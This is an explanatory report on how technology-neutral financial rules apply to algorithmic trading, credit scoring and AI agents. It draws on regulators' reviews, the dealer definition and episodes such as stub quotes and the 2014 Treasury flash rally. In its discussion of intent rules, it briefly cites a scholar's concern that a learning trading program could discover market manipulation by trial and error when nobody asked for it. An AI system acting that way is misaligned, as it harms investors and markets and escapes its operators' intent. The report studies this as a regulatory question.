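# Technology-neutral rules and automated actors: lessons from trading and credit scoring for AI agents

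## How rules identify who must obey them

A technology-neutral rule states a duty or a result and applies whatever tools people use. A ban on fraud, for example, covers fraud by letter, telephone or software. Financial regulation relies heavily on such rules. *Hard Law and Soft Law Regulations of Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management* (Buczynski, Steffek and colleagues, 2023) surveys the law that bears on AI in that industry, mainly in Britain and the European Union, and describes most of it as deliberately technology-neutral.

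Over the last few decades, software has taken over much of the work that these rules govern. Programs quote prices on stock exchanges, break up and route customers' orders, and score loan applicants. Firms and customers are now starting to hand similar work to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as placing orders or making payments, to reach a goal someone has set. A technology-neutral rule usually survives such a change on paper, but it may apply only to certain users of the technology. Many rules bind only a "dealer" or a "lender", or only someone who intends to deceive. The long record of how such rules have fared in automated trading and credit scoring is some guide to how AI agents will affect them.

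### Why lawmakers like neutral rules, and what they cost

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) writes that lawmakers hope neutral drafting will keep the law from favouring one technology over an equivalent one and from going out of date when technology changes. Her example is a law requiring every new vehicle to have ABS brakes, which stop the wheels from locking. Such a law excludes any other brake that works as well. A neutral version would require every vehicle to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road, whatever type of brake it used.

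A test written with known machines in mind can exclude ones nobody has thought of yet. A car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit would fail the stopping test, although it would save lives just as well. The drafter can include such a car by stating a more general goal, but a rule as general as "All must act so as to preserve human life" covers every possible car and gives engineers no specific standard to meet. Bennett Moses advises drafting at the most general level at which the rule still works in practice, and leaving the rest to agencies and courts. Her case for agencies rested partly on *Chevron*, the doctrine under which US courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so an agency that wants to stretch an old definition to cover a new kind of firm now has a harder time in court.

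Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, described a trade-off between making a law last and making clear to people how it applies to them. Koops proposes mixing abstract and concrete rules across several levels of legislation and reviewing them periodically. Vague rules can be harder for small companies to follow. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) points out that any company can understand an order to install a certain component, but a small company may have to guess which equipment will meet a performance standard.

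Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that advocates of technology neutrality use the term in several different senses, and questioned whether neutrality achieves what legislators want from it. The sense that matters for trading and credit is regulating behaviour rather than technology, which is the sense Linford (2016) gives in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*.

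Linford was replying to Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), the most thorough attack on the idea. It concerns the US Copyright Act of 1976, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". In Linford's summary, Greenberg first objects that Congress could not predict the drawbacks of applying the old law to inventions it had not imagined. Greenberg also argues that broad wording leaves many cases unclear, and that legislators who believe a neutral statute needs no updating leave people to fight over those cases in court. Judges then differ over whether to look at how a machine works or at what it produces. Greenberg's last objection is that a rule that treats new business models like old ones may in effect protect the old ones. Linford accepts most of this but doubts that narrow technology categories would help, because a statute built from them would have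 unclear cases around every category.

History supports both sides. US courts normally exclude a written record if its author does not testify. An exception for business records once required, among other things, the original or first permanent copy. That requirement named no technology, but its drafters had paper in mind. Computers overwrite their records as they go, so there was no original to produce. Bennett Moses recounts that many courts altered the rule and admitted the printouts. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote for digital tape, fared worse. It has brought copyright owners no compensation for the far larger volume of copying over the internet. The business-records example is more instructive here because it shows that neutral wording can rest on an unstated assumption about how the world works, and that a court may repair the rule once the assumption fails.

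### Firms, activities and the perimeter

Financial rules also differ in how they identify whom they bind. An entity-based rule imposes duties on a defined kind of firm or person, such as a bank or a registered dealer, while an activity-based rule imposes them on anyone who carries on a defined activity, such as giving investment advice. The regulatory perimeter is the line between those who need authorisation or registration and those who do not. In practice, much of that line is set by licensing requirements. *Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses "regulated activity" to mean one that only a firm with the right licence may perform.

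Economists at the Bank for International Settlements draw the distinction differently. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) criticize the whole debate as imprecise and classify rules by what they constrain rather than whom they name. They call a minimum capital requirement entity-based because it limits a combination of activities on one balance sheet, and a cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house activity-based because it limits lending alone. The two methods can classify the same rule differently. A mortgage cap that applies only to banks constrains one activity but binds one kind of firm, and Borio and colleagues note that this leaves room for other lenders to avoid it. Because the question here is who must obey a rule, this report uses "entity-based" and "activity-based" to describe whom the rule names.

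Activity-based rules apply to anyone who performs a given activity, so they can cover new kinds of firm. This is the idea behind the slogan "same activity, same regulation". *Fintech regulation* (2021) argues that the scope for this approach is limited, and that large technology companies moving into finance need more entity-based rules. Ehrentraud and colleagues agree, partly because the greatest risks from such companies come from the combination of their financial and other businesses, which no rule about a single activity covers.

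Many actual rules combine entity-based and activity-based approaches, as the US rules for dealers do. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires most brokers and dealers to register, and registration brings duties on capital, records and conduct that attach to the firm. Those duties are entity-based, but the Act defines a dealer by its activity. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 3—Definitions and Application (15 USC 78c)*, a dealer is a person "engaged in the business of buying and selling securities" for its own account, excluding anyone who does so but "not as a part of a regular business". Lawyers call the excluded person a trader. The SEC's *Guide to Broker-Dealer Registration* (2008), written by the staff of the US securities regulator, lists questions for firms about what they do: whether they quote prices for both purchases and sales, whether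 they do business with the public, and whether they handle investors' money. A firm that answers yes to any of them may need to register.

The wording is neutral about tools. A dealer may buy and sell "through a broker or otherwise", and the definition applies whether a human or a program picks the price. But the Act limits "person" to human beings, companies and government bodies, so the dealer can be the firm that runs an algorithm, but not the algorithm itself.

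### Some market and credit vocabulary

An order book is an exchange's running list of unaccepted offers to buy and sell a security. The bid is the highest price anyone in the book will pay, the ask is the lowest price at which anyone will sell, and the bid-ask spread is the difference between them. A broker trades for customers, as their agent. A dealer trades for itself, as principal. A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread if it can buy at the bid and sell at the ask before the price moves against it. Under the Exchange Act, a market maker is always some sort of dealer, so a firm that does a market maker's work but does not meet the definition of a dealer is not legally a market maker.

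Algorithmic trading is trading in which software sets the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human action. Some of this software follows fixed if-then instructions, and some learned its behaviour from data. Buczynski and colleagues use the word AI only for systems that perform tasks associated with intelligence, such as reasoning or learning from experience. As a working description, a high-frequency trading firm trades its own money at very high speed and usually ends the day with little or no position. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) reported that the term had no precise legal or regulatory definition, which makes it harder to write a rule for such firms.

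A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, usually based on their borrowing history. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act listed credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI but, as Buczynski and colleagues observe, did not clearly define a credit score.

The firm that builds an AI agent's software and the firm that uses it are often different. The model provider trains and supplies the AI model the agent runs on, and the deployer is the firm or person that uses the agent.

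### Four assumptions about the actor

People who draft rules tend to make assumptions about who will be acting. Four of these assumptions matter most once software does the acting. Rules typically leave all four unstated, and a single rule may depend on several.

Drafters assume that whoever does the regulated work will fit the legal definition of the regulated actor. A perimeter gap arises when a different kind of firm takes over the work and falls outside that definition. In banking, for example, Ehrentraud and colleagues describe how technology companies can in effect reassemble the parts of a bank's business without holding a banking licence.

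They also assume that the actor has intentions. Rules against market manipulation often forbid trading with a certain purpose, and rules against price-fixing forbid an agreement. This leaves an intent gap when software produces conduct that no person chose. Azzutti, in *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, distinguishes manipulation by people using AI as a tool from what he calls "AI-dependent" manipulation, where the opacity of an advanced system can leave human intent unclear. One reply is that somebody is always answerable. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives accountable for their departments, and Buczynski and colleagues argue that this must include decisions made by AI, since otherwise firms could use AI to escape the regime. Their argument seems right, but a charge of manipulation may still need proof of what someone meant, even when it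 is clear who answers for the conduct.

A third assumption is that the actor can explain its actions. US law requires a lender that turns an applicant down to give its reasons, and the EU's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A reasons gap opens when the model or the firm that made the decision cannot readily supply this explanation. An engineer can trace a refusal through a set of if-then instructions, but tracing one is harder when a model combines hundreds of variables in ways it learned from data. A lender that bought the score from another firm may know even less about the reasons for it.

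Finally, drafters assume that they can trace a harm to one firm. Most duties apply to a single firm and cover its own conduct, controls and customers. This leaves a between-firms gap when harm arises from the interaction of several firms' systems. Azzutti argues that as AI spreads through trading, interactions between algorithms intensify and help to change how the market works as a complex system.

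A rule can still work when one of its assumptions fails. A court may read the definition broadly, as courts did with computer printouts, or the regulator may find another rule that fits. Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that general law on fraud, harm and contract rarely needs rewriting for a new technology. So each gap shows where a rule might have failed, but finding out whether it did requires evidence.

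### One sell order, handled twice

Suppose that Ruth wants to sell 1,000 shares. The people, firms and prices are invented.

In the older version, Ruth telephones her broker, who carries the order to the exchange floor. There a specialist, an exchange member whose job is to keep a market going in that share, is bidding $20.00 and asking $20.10. He buys all 1,000 shares for his own account, and Ruth receives $20,000. If he can resell them at his asking price, he makes $100. Both men fit their legal definitions. The broker is in the business of trading for the account of others, and the statute on exchange members, which OpenJurist reproduces, provides for specialists by name and lets regulators permit them to act as both broker and dealer. If the specialist had cut his bid just before the order arrived, an investigator could have asked him why, and any loss to Ruth would have been traceable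 to him.

In the newer version, Ruth taps a button in the app of Alder, a brokerage firm. Alder is as much a broker as the man on the telephone, because the definition depends on being in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others", whatever the method. Alder's algorithm cuts the order into five slices of 200 shares and sends them to the exchange one at a time. Somebody at Alder chose the program and its goal, so the intention to sell is there, but nobody chose the timing or size of any one slice. Whether Alder can explain the timing and sizes afterwards depends on the program.

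The bids in the order book come from Birch, a high-frequency trading firm with no customers. Birch's algorithm buys the opening slice at $20.00, then lowers its bid to $19.90 because a sale often means more selling to come. It is unclear whether Birch is a dealer. It quotes both sides of the market all day, which suggests that it is, according to the SEC staff's list. But it does no business with the public and holds nobody else's money, which suggests that it isn't, and its lawyers will say that it is a trader. If a regulator suspects that some of Birch's bids were never meant to trade, it will have to examine the program and the people who built and approved it, because there is no floor specialist to question.

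Then the two programs begin to affect each other. Alder's instructions are to sell faster when the price falls, and Birch's are to bid lower when sales come faster. The five slices sell at $20.00, $19.90, $19.75, $19.55 and $19.30, and Ruth receives $19,700, which is $300 less than she got on the floor. These prices only illustrate the mechanism, and real algorithms may well get a customer a better price than a specialist did.

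| Step | Fits a legal definition? | Has intentions? | Can give reasons? | Harm traces to one firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human broker takes the order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist buys the shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alder's algorithm slices and sends the order | Yes | For the sale, yes; for each slice, no | Depends on the program | Yes |
| Birch's algorithm buys and lowers its bid | Disputed | For the strategy, yes; for each bid, no | Depends on the program | Yes |
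| The two algorithms react to each other | Alder yes, Birch disputed | Nobody intended the slide | Each firm for its own half | No |

The column on reasons matters least in this example because few trading rules require a firm to tell a customer why it bid what it did. It would matter a great deal if Ruth were applying for a loan. Her best complaint is against Alder, which owes her a duty of best execution as her broker. Roughly, it must look for the best terms reasonably available. Alder can reply that it sold every slice at the highest bid in the book at that moment. Birch was not her broker, so it owed her no such duty.

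## Three views of what went wrong and what should follow

A regulator could respond to Ruth's missing $300 by asking Alder why its program sells faster when the price falls, and deciding whether selling that way meets the duty of best execution Alder already owes her. Lawmakers could make both firms test their programs for this kind of spiral before using them. Or somebody could watch the whole order book, because neither firm can see the other's instructions.

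People who study AI in finance divide along similar lines. Some think firms' existing duties are enough if regulators explain and enforce them. Some want rules about the software itself. Others want oversight to extend beyond the firm that uses the software, either to the market as a whole or to the companies that supply the AI. One person can hold more than one of these views. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), led a review for its board of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) concluded both that the present rules are sound and that supervisors who look at one firm at a time will miss some important risks.

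### Existing duties are enough

The simplest argument for leaving the rules alone is that a firm answers for its tools. Britain's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes selling products that meet their needs and give fair value. Its Senior Managers Regime requires accountable executives to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their departments. A firm that sells people products they don't need has the same problem under the Consumer Duty whether a salesman or a model chose the products, and the same executive has to explain it. Mills thinks personal responsibility could matter a great deal in a race to adopt AI. A firm chasing growth may treat fines as a business expense, but its executives are less likely to see damage to their own careers that way.

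Broad duties may also last longer. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, said, "Legislation will never keep up." Firms have traditionally validated a model at a fixed point. Mills finds that this doesn't always work for general-purpose AI models, whose behaviour can drift, and counts more than 20 new frontier models during the months of his review. If lawmakers had written the one-off check into a detailed rule, firms could now be complying with it while missing the problem, whereas a duty to deliver good outcomes requires whatever checking the current model needs.

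On this view, past trouble with automation usually came from poor supervision or unclear duties under existing rules, and a new statute would fix neither problem. The FCA's policy in 2026 has followed this reasoning. When the Mills Review was launched in January, the law firm A&O Shearman reported that the FCA still planned no extra AI rules because its existing ones "mitigate many of the risks associated with AI". In October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and its testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the purpose as helping firms apply the existing framework. Ashley Alder, who chairs the FCA, responded to the Mills Review by crediting the same two regimes with helping the regulator keep pace.

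Most of the industry seems to agree. Mills received 140 written submissions and reports that respondents wanted to know how to apply the present system to AI and did not ask for a different one. No firm argued for changing who is accountable under the Senior Managers Regime. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, supported staying technology-neutral "rather than creating a standalone AI rulebook". UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, had earlier warned regulators against premature guidance as well as premature rules. Many of these respondents would have to comply with anything new, so their support for the current rules is weak evidence that those rules protect customers. It is better evidence that firms accept responsibility for what their AI does.

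They are less sure that they can meet that responsibility. Respondents told Mills that the rules would become harder to apply as AI made more decisions, and many firms said they had little insight into, or control over, the models they buy. Mills expects the Senior Managers Regime to work well while people make the decisions, and to come under pressure once they only approve what the AI has prepared or watch it act. A supporter of the current rules can reply that an executive who can't control a model shouldn't give it the job. Holding the executive responsible anyway gives the firm a reason to demand better information from its supplier, or to find another one. This reply seems right for a firm with a choice of suppliers, but it is much weaker if there are only a few and none will negotiate.

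Existing duties also do nothing about companies they don't bind. Rathi himself mentions "buy now, pay later" credit, which lets shoppers split a purchase into instalments. It took about six years to come inside the regulatory perimeter, although he says the FCA intervened sooner. The same problem may be arising with AI agents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. But stating expectations does not place a software company under the Consumer Duty or give it a responsible senior manager.

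Rathi says that some areas will still need detailed rules, but that in others traditional rule-making "simply won't work anymore". His disagreement with people who want rules for algorithms is therefore partly about which areas need detailed rules.

### Rules should cover the software itself

A regulator who favors broad principles can still write AI rules. Michael Selig chairs the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US trading in futures and many other derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency's Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), written for a law firm where Selig used to work, describes his approach as principles-based. It notes that he and the SEC chairman promised in January to regulate with the "minimum effective dose".

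In May, however, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon* (Corso, 2026) reported that the agency might regulate how exchanges and other regulated firms use AI. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* adds that Selig expects algorithms for trading or advice to need guardrails. By late October he was promising a "grounded" approach to agentic finance and asking the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. He has neither said that existing duties suffice nor committed to a particular set of algorithm rules.

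How Selig wants his agency to work may partly explain this. Giancarlo and colleagues report that he told enforcement staff to police fraud, abuse and manipulation rather than make policy through the cases they bring. He also wants to issue less of the piecemeal guidance that changes with each administration. The FCA relies on supervisors and guidance to work out what a broad duty means for each new technology. An agency that gives up much of that flexibility probably has to put more in its rules.

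The main argument for algorithm-specific rules is that a duty to produce a good outcome gives a regulator a clear case only after the outcome is bad and somebody can show why. With opaque software, that point may come late, and the evidence may not exist. Rules about the software can require precautions beforehand. The usual proposals are to test an algorithm before using it, register it with a regulator, mark its orders so that investigators can identify them, and keep a means of shutting it off. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, already imposes several such requirements on firms that trade by algorithm.

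Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, finds the AI Act, the general law on AI that the EU adopted in 2024, more prescriptive than MiFID II and potentially superior to it. MiFID II places its algorithm duties on the trading firms that deploy the software, while the AI Act places detailed duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. Azzutti would apply a smaller version of the AI Act's risk-based scheme within algorithmic trading.

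His reason is that trading software has changed in kind. He describes three overlapping generations, dated by published research rather than by when firms began using them. In the 1980s, human experts wrote the programs' if-then instructions. From about 2000, programs began to learn patterns from data. From about 2010, researchers added deep learning, which passes data through many layers of simple calculations and can be very hard to interpret. The most troubling method for a regulator is reinforcement learning, in which someone at the firm sets a reward and the program tries out strategies, keeping those that earn the most. Because the program finds the strategy, a rule that depends on the firm being able to read it in the code will miss something that a requirement to test the program's behavior in different markets may catch.

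In 2024 Azzutti called the threats to markets "relatively underexplored and poorly understood", and said that legal scholars had yet to substantiate many of them. His comparison shows that one law requires more than another, but not that the extra requirements would have prevented a particular loss.

Ghetti, Novelli and colleagues make a similar case in *Why Europe Needs a 'MiFID III' for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, with more attention to ordinary investors. They start from who bears the loss. A bank that relies on a bad model when lending loses its own money, whereas an investment firm that relies on one loses its client's. The investment firm therefore has less financial reason to find the error, so the rules matter more.

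Ghetti and colleagues identify three risks. First, bad data can spread through automated decisions and, if many firms use the same tool, cause the same error at all of them. Second, a system may recommend products that don't fit a client's goals or tolerance for risk, and generative AI makes this harder to check because it can give different answers to the same question. Third, trading algorithms affect prices and market stability, which affects the deals and advice that investors get. MiFID II requires firms to act in the client's best interest and recommend suitable products. But on their reading, it has no binding rules on how firms design AI models, manage data, explain results or keep an audit trail. Non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) encourages firms to "know their algorithms". MiFID II doesn't cover software developers.

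The AI Act does not fill the gap, because it classes credit scoring and insurance pricing as high-risk but not investment advice or portfolio management. If a customer asks her bank for a loan and a plan to invest her pension, the Act's requirements on data, testing, documentation and human oversight apply to the system that scores the loan but mostly not to the one that plans the pension. Yet a mistake in the pension plan might cost her more, and she might not notice it for 20 years.

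Lawmakers could fix this by adding investment services to the high-risk list, but Ghetti and colleagues reject that as "blunt and insufficiently tailored" to financial regulation. They prefer to revise MiFID II itself and turn ESMA's guidance into binding rules on governance, testing, traceability and oversight of suitability assessments. This "MiFID III" would keep the existing duty to the client. It does not include the registration or shut-off requirements that people often propose for trading algorithms, which makes some sense because a shut-off is most useful when a program can do great damage in seconds, and bad pension advice causes harm slowly. To investigate such advice, someone needs a record of the client's data and the version of the model used.

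The strongest reply is that the suitability duty already covers bad advice, so new rules would mostly add paperwork that goes out of date. Making ESMA's guidance binding would change little for firms that already follow it, and if other firms ignore it and clients suffer, supervisors can enforce the existing duty. But supervisors must be able to prove the breach, and without records they may not be able to. Even a pure outcome rule therefore depends on traceability, which makes it the hardest part of the proposal to dismiss. Mills, who wants to keep Britain's outcome-based system, also asks the FCA to develop standards for how firms record and demonstrate what their AI agents did. The case for dictating how firms design their models is weaker, because Ghetti and colleagues support it by comparing the two laws rather than by pointing to clients who lost money.

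### Oversight should extend beyond the firm that uses the software

Mills argues at length that a firm can meet its existing duties, test its software thoroughly and still contribute to a harm it has no way of seeing. This is consistent with his praise for the current framework, because he thinks its duties work for matters a firm can control, but that AI will create more matters that no single firm controls.

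Mills gives three causes. The first to appear is concentration. Firms told him they depend on a small group of mostly American models and a few giant cloud companies. If one supplier fails, many firms stop working at the same time. Even without a failure, firms using the same model may behave alike and, for example, all withdraw from the same type of customer. Automation, the second cause, then lets a problem spread through connected services before anyone catches it. Complexity, the third, hides the problem as it grows, partly because highly personalised decisions are hard to compare. Mills writes that none of this is "visible firm by firm."

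He also describes how, when a supplier updates a widely used model, each firm might notice only a change too small to act on. As an invented example, suppose that 20 lenders use the same credit model. Each gets 500 applications a month from self-employed people and normally refuses 20% of them, or 100. If applicants are independent of each other, chance alone typically moves that figure by about 9, the square root of 500 × 0.2 × 0.8. If an update raises the refusal rate to 22%, each lender refuses about 110 people, which looks like an ordinary month.

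Across all 20 lenders, refusals rise from 2,000 to 2,200. Chance would typically move the total by 40, so a rise of 200 is five times the usual variation and very unlikely to be luck. A supervisor with every lender's figures could spot the rise within a month, whereas a single lender would need about 20 months of its own figures to be equally sure. The supervisor would still have to work out the cause, since a recession could also raise refusals everywhere.

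The evidence for the three causes is uneven. Firms told Mills that they already rely on a few suppliers. Herding and the rapid spread of harm are mostly predictions, and some respondents noted that earlier innovations had similar effects. Mills also describes a large change that would involve no fault. About £300 billion of British savings sits in low-interest accounts. If enough customers had AI agents that kept moving their money to the best rate, he says, the agents could together "in theory" change how banks price savings accounts, even though each was doing its job.

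Mills's main remedy is an "Agentic Supervisory Model". The FCA would use AI to examine trades, prices, complaints and other outcomes across many firms in near real time. It would also map which firms depend on the same suppliers and stress-test how their systems behave together. The regulator's AI could prepare an information request or flag a suspicious pattern, but a human supervisor would decide whether to intervene. Mills also wants the FCA and other authorities to consider a joint plan for incidents that affect many firms through a shared AI system. Rathi accepts much of the diagnosis. He expects "risks that no one firm, regulator or sector can fully see", and says the FCA is already exploring agentic AI to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets.

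Pooled figures are useful only if firms send comparable data promptly, and Mills recognises that smaller firms may need more time or simpler ways to report. He also warns that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking unless the FCA decides carefully which signals matter.

The FCA may also see a problem but lack power over its cause, such as a supplier it doesn't authorise. Britain's Critical Third Parties regime partly addresses this. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and regulators can then oversee the services it provides to finance. The regime covers a cloud company whose collapse would stop the banks, but is less suited to a model that gives many people slightly bad advice without threatening the system. Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking the government for wider powers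 of this kind.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing rules on the companies that develop the most capable AI models rather than on particular models or uses. Lawmakers often identify powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them, but such thresholds can go out of date as methods change. A company's total spending on AI research and development may be a steadier sign that it is working at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks come from how the company as a whole behaves, including how it protects its models and uses them internally, and a rule about one released product would miss those risks.

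Ehrentraud and colleagues made a similar argument about technology companies in finance. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument applies only partly to finance, because they are concerned with the most serious dangers of advanced AI rather than with loans or share prices. For example, a developer with excellent security could still supply a model that gives poor pension advice.

System-wide supervision and regulation of developers would also catch different problems. In the lending example, a supervisor with pooled figures would notice the extra refusals only after they had begun to harm people, and might have no power over the supplier. A regulator of AI developers could require a test or a warning before each update, but it would have no loan figures to examine, and a specialist seller of credit models might be too small for it to cover. In Ruth's case, Alder and Birch may each have written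 their own program. Rules for AI developers would then not protect her, and only someone watching the order book could see the two programs pushing the price down together.

Moving duties upstream also requires defining who counts as a frontier developer, and the next important company may not fit the definition. The definition of a dealer may have had the same weakness.

### What the disagreement turns on

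The three positions offer different accounts of what happened when software took over trading and lending, and different predictions about what AI agents will change. Six questions matter most.

- Did legal definitions miss the firms that took over the work? If high-frequency firms did a dealer's work for years without a dealer's duties, it is no use saying that existing duties were enough, because those firms didn't have them. It also matters whether anyone was worse off. A firm outside the definition may have given investors better prices than the dealers it replaced.
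- Did harm arise between firms? The case for system-wide supervision is strong if each firm behaved acceptably and the market still broke. If investigators traced most of the damage to one careless order or one untested program, then better controls at a single firm might have been enough.
- Can rules about intent reach software? Defenders of existing duties can point to the people who designed and approved the program. That works well if those people wanted the forbidden result. Azzutti's concern is a program that discovers manipulation by trial and error when nobody asked for it, so evidence that learning systems really do this would count heavily in his favour.
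- Can a lender still give real reasons when a complex model refuses a loan? A list of reasons that would fit almost any applicant doesn't prove that the duty survived. If the lender can't give true reasons because another company built the score, regulators may need to reach that company too.
- Did rules written for algorithms do better than neutral ones? Europe and the United States have tried enough of them to allow some comparison. Fewer accidents or faster investigations would support Azzutti and Ghetti and colleagues, but a larger pile of compliance documents would not.
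- Are AI agents different from earlier trading and credit software? An older program usually did one job for the firm that ran it. An agent may act for a customer through several companies, using a model that yet another company trained and can alter. People who trust existing duties have to show that someone in that chain can still control the agent and answer for it. Those who want new rules have to show why the older remedies for automated trading and lending would fail here.

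## High-frequency firms that made markets without being dealers

The legal definition of a dealer missed some of the firms that took over market making, mostly in Treasury securities, the tradable debt of the US government. Many high-frequency firms in that market never registered as dealers. In stocks, they typically did, because registration got them onto the exchanges. The SEC tried to require the unregistered firms to register in 2024, but a federal court ruled that it had no power to do so because a dealer under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 must have customers.

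### From specialists to volunteers

The specialist who bought Ruth's shares had obligations that Birch does not have. His exchange assigned him the stock and required him to keep a fair and orderly market in it, as far as practicable. When sellers outnumbered buyers, he was supposed to bid for shares himself to slow the fall in price. He was also supposed to trade for his own account only as much as the market needed, though nobody expected him to ruin himself propping up a price. In return, he saw the orders coming in, and much of the trading in the stock went through him.

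An electronic order book doesn't need anyone in that position, because the exchange's computer matches the orders. Any firm with a fast connection can post a bid and an ask and try to earn the spread. A high-frequency firm can sign up with an exchange as a market maker and accept some duty to quote, or it can post much the same quotes without signing up, and stop whenever it likes. The New York Stock Exchange replaced its specialists in 2008 with "designated market makers", who still have duties to the market but no longer face the old limit on trading for themselves.

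Even market makers, which had a duty to keep both a bid and an ask in the market, could comply in name only by posting stub quotes, such as a bid of one penny or an offer to sell at $100,000 (SEC, 2010). The drafters of this duty evidently assumed that a firm would be willing to trade at the prices it quoted.

On May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, some orders used up all the serious quotes and reached stub quotes. Many of the trades at extreme prices that day, which the exchanges later cancelled, were against stub quotes, according to the law firm Orrick's *SEC Approves Rules Prohibiting Market Maker Stub Quotes*. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, proposed banning stub quotes that September. The SEC received no comments on the proposal, and the ban took effect in December.

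Market makers now had to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best price in the national market. *SEC approves new rule blocking market maker 'stub quotes'* (Langton, 2010) reported that the permitted distance ran from 8% to 30%, depending on the case. If the best bid for a share is $20.00, an 8% band allows a market maker to bid as low as $18.40, and a 30% band allows $14.00. Either limit prevents a sale at a penny, but a bid of $18.40 still doesn't help Ruth much.

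The firms that used stub quotes to meet this duty were already legally market makers, so the definition covered them, but the duty required too little. Regulators fixed that by adding a numerical standard to the vague duty, though the standard bound only firms that had accepted the duty.

### Why stock-trading firms registered anyway

US regulators usually call these firms principal trading firms, or PTFs. A PTF trades its own money, almost entirely by algorithm. Many PTFs are high-frequency firms, but some are not fast at all.

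The Exchange Act lets an exchange admit only registered brokers and dealers as members. In *Further Definition of "As a Part of a Regular Business"* (2024), the release that set out its new dealer rule, the SEC explained that stock-trading PTFs usually want membership because trading directly on an exchange is faster and cheaper. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade association for brokers and banks, told the SEC that the Market Access Rule had given PTFs another reason to register. Under that rule, a PTF that reaches the exchange through another firm's brokerage must first run its orders through that broker's risk controls, so many PTFs registered in order to send orders directly.

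So a real Birch would probably have registered, even if its lawyers thought it wasn't a "dealer". The definition had little effect here because the law required firms to register to get something they wanted from the exchanges.

Registration left a smaller gap, because some registered firms could still avoid joining FINRA. A registered firm must normally join unless it trades only on exchanges where it is a member. Rule 15b9-1 exempted some exchange members that had no customer accounts, even if they also traded elsewhere. It allowed them only a small amount of income from trading off their own exchanges, but trading for their own account did not count towards that limit, so the limit did not constrain high-frequency firms, which traded only for their own accounts. According to Peña, Aronoff and colleagues, in *Amendments to SEA Rule 15b9-1*, the exemption let certain proprietary trading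 firms and options market makers avoid the costs of FINRA membership.

In August 2023 the SEC abolished both the allowance and the exclusion for proprietary trading, leaving narrow exemptions for routing orders and for certain trades that combine stocks and options (SEC, 2023). Firms had 365 days from publication to comply (FindKnowDo, *SEC Narrows Exemption from FINRA Membership*), so the deadline fell in September 2024. The later judgment on the dealer definition did not affect these amendments, which appear to remain in force. They apply only to firms that have registered as brokers or dealers, so they don't help with firms that have never registered.

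### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

Treasury securities trade away from the exchanges. Dealers and other large firms trade the newest issues with one another on electronic platforms, and a PTF can use those platforms without registering as a dealer. The SEC put PTFs' share of this "interdealer" market at about half of daily volume. (The other large part of the Treasury market, where dealers trade with their customers, is not in that figure.)

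At 8:30 on the morning of October 15, 2014, the government published slightly weak retail sales figures. News like that would normally have lowered the yield on the ten-year Treasury note by about 2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), but the yield fell 11 basis points in 25 minutes. Then, at 9:33, it dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in just over six minutes, and within another five it was back at 1.99%. Nobody found any news that explained the drop or the rebound. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, and a drop of 16 basis points raises the price of a ten-year note by roughly 1.4%, which is a lot for a market that investors use as a safe haven.

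The yield moved within a 37-basis-point range that day and closed only 6 basis points below where it began. Since 1998 it had moved further within a day only three times, each after major policy news. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), prepared by staff from five agencies, examined the day's orders and trades. PTFs did more than half of the trading, much as they did on the ordinary days used for comparison. Their share rose further as prices shot up.

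| Cash Treasury market | 9:33 to 9:39, prices rising | 9:39 to 9:45, prices falling |
|---|---|---|
| PTFs' share of trading in the ten-year note | 73.5% | 62.3% |
| Bank-dealers' share of trading in the ten-year note | 21.4% | 33.6% |
| PTFs' share of orders at the three best prices | 80% | about 65% |
| Bank-dealers' share of orders at the three best prices | under 15% | about 30% |

The staff sorted firms by business model and corporate structure, so "PTF" here includes both registered and unregistered firms. The figures show how much of the work PTFs had taken over, but not whether the unregistered firms behaved worse.

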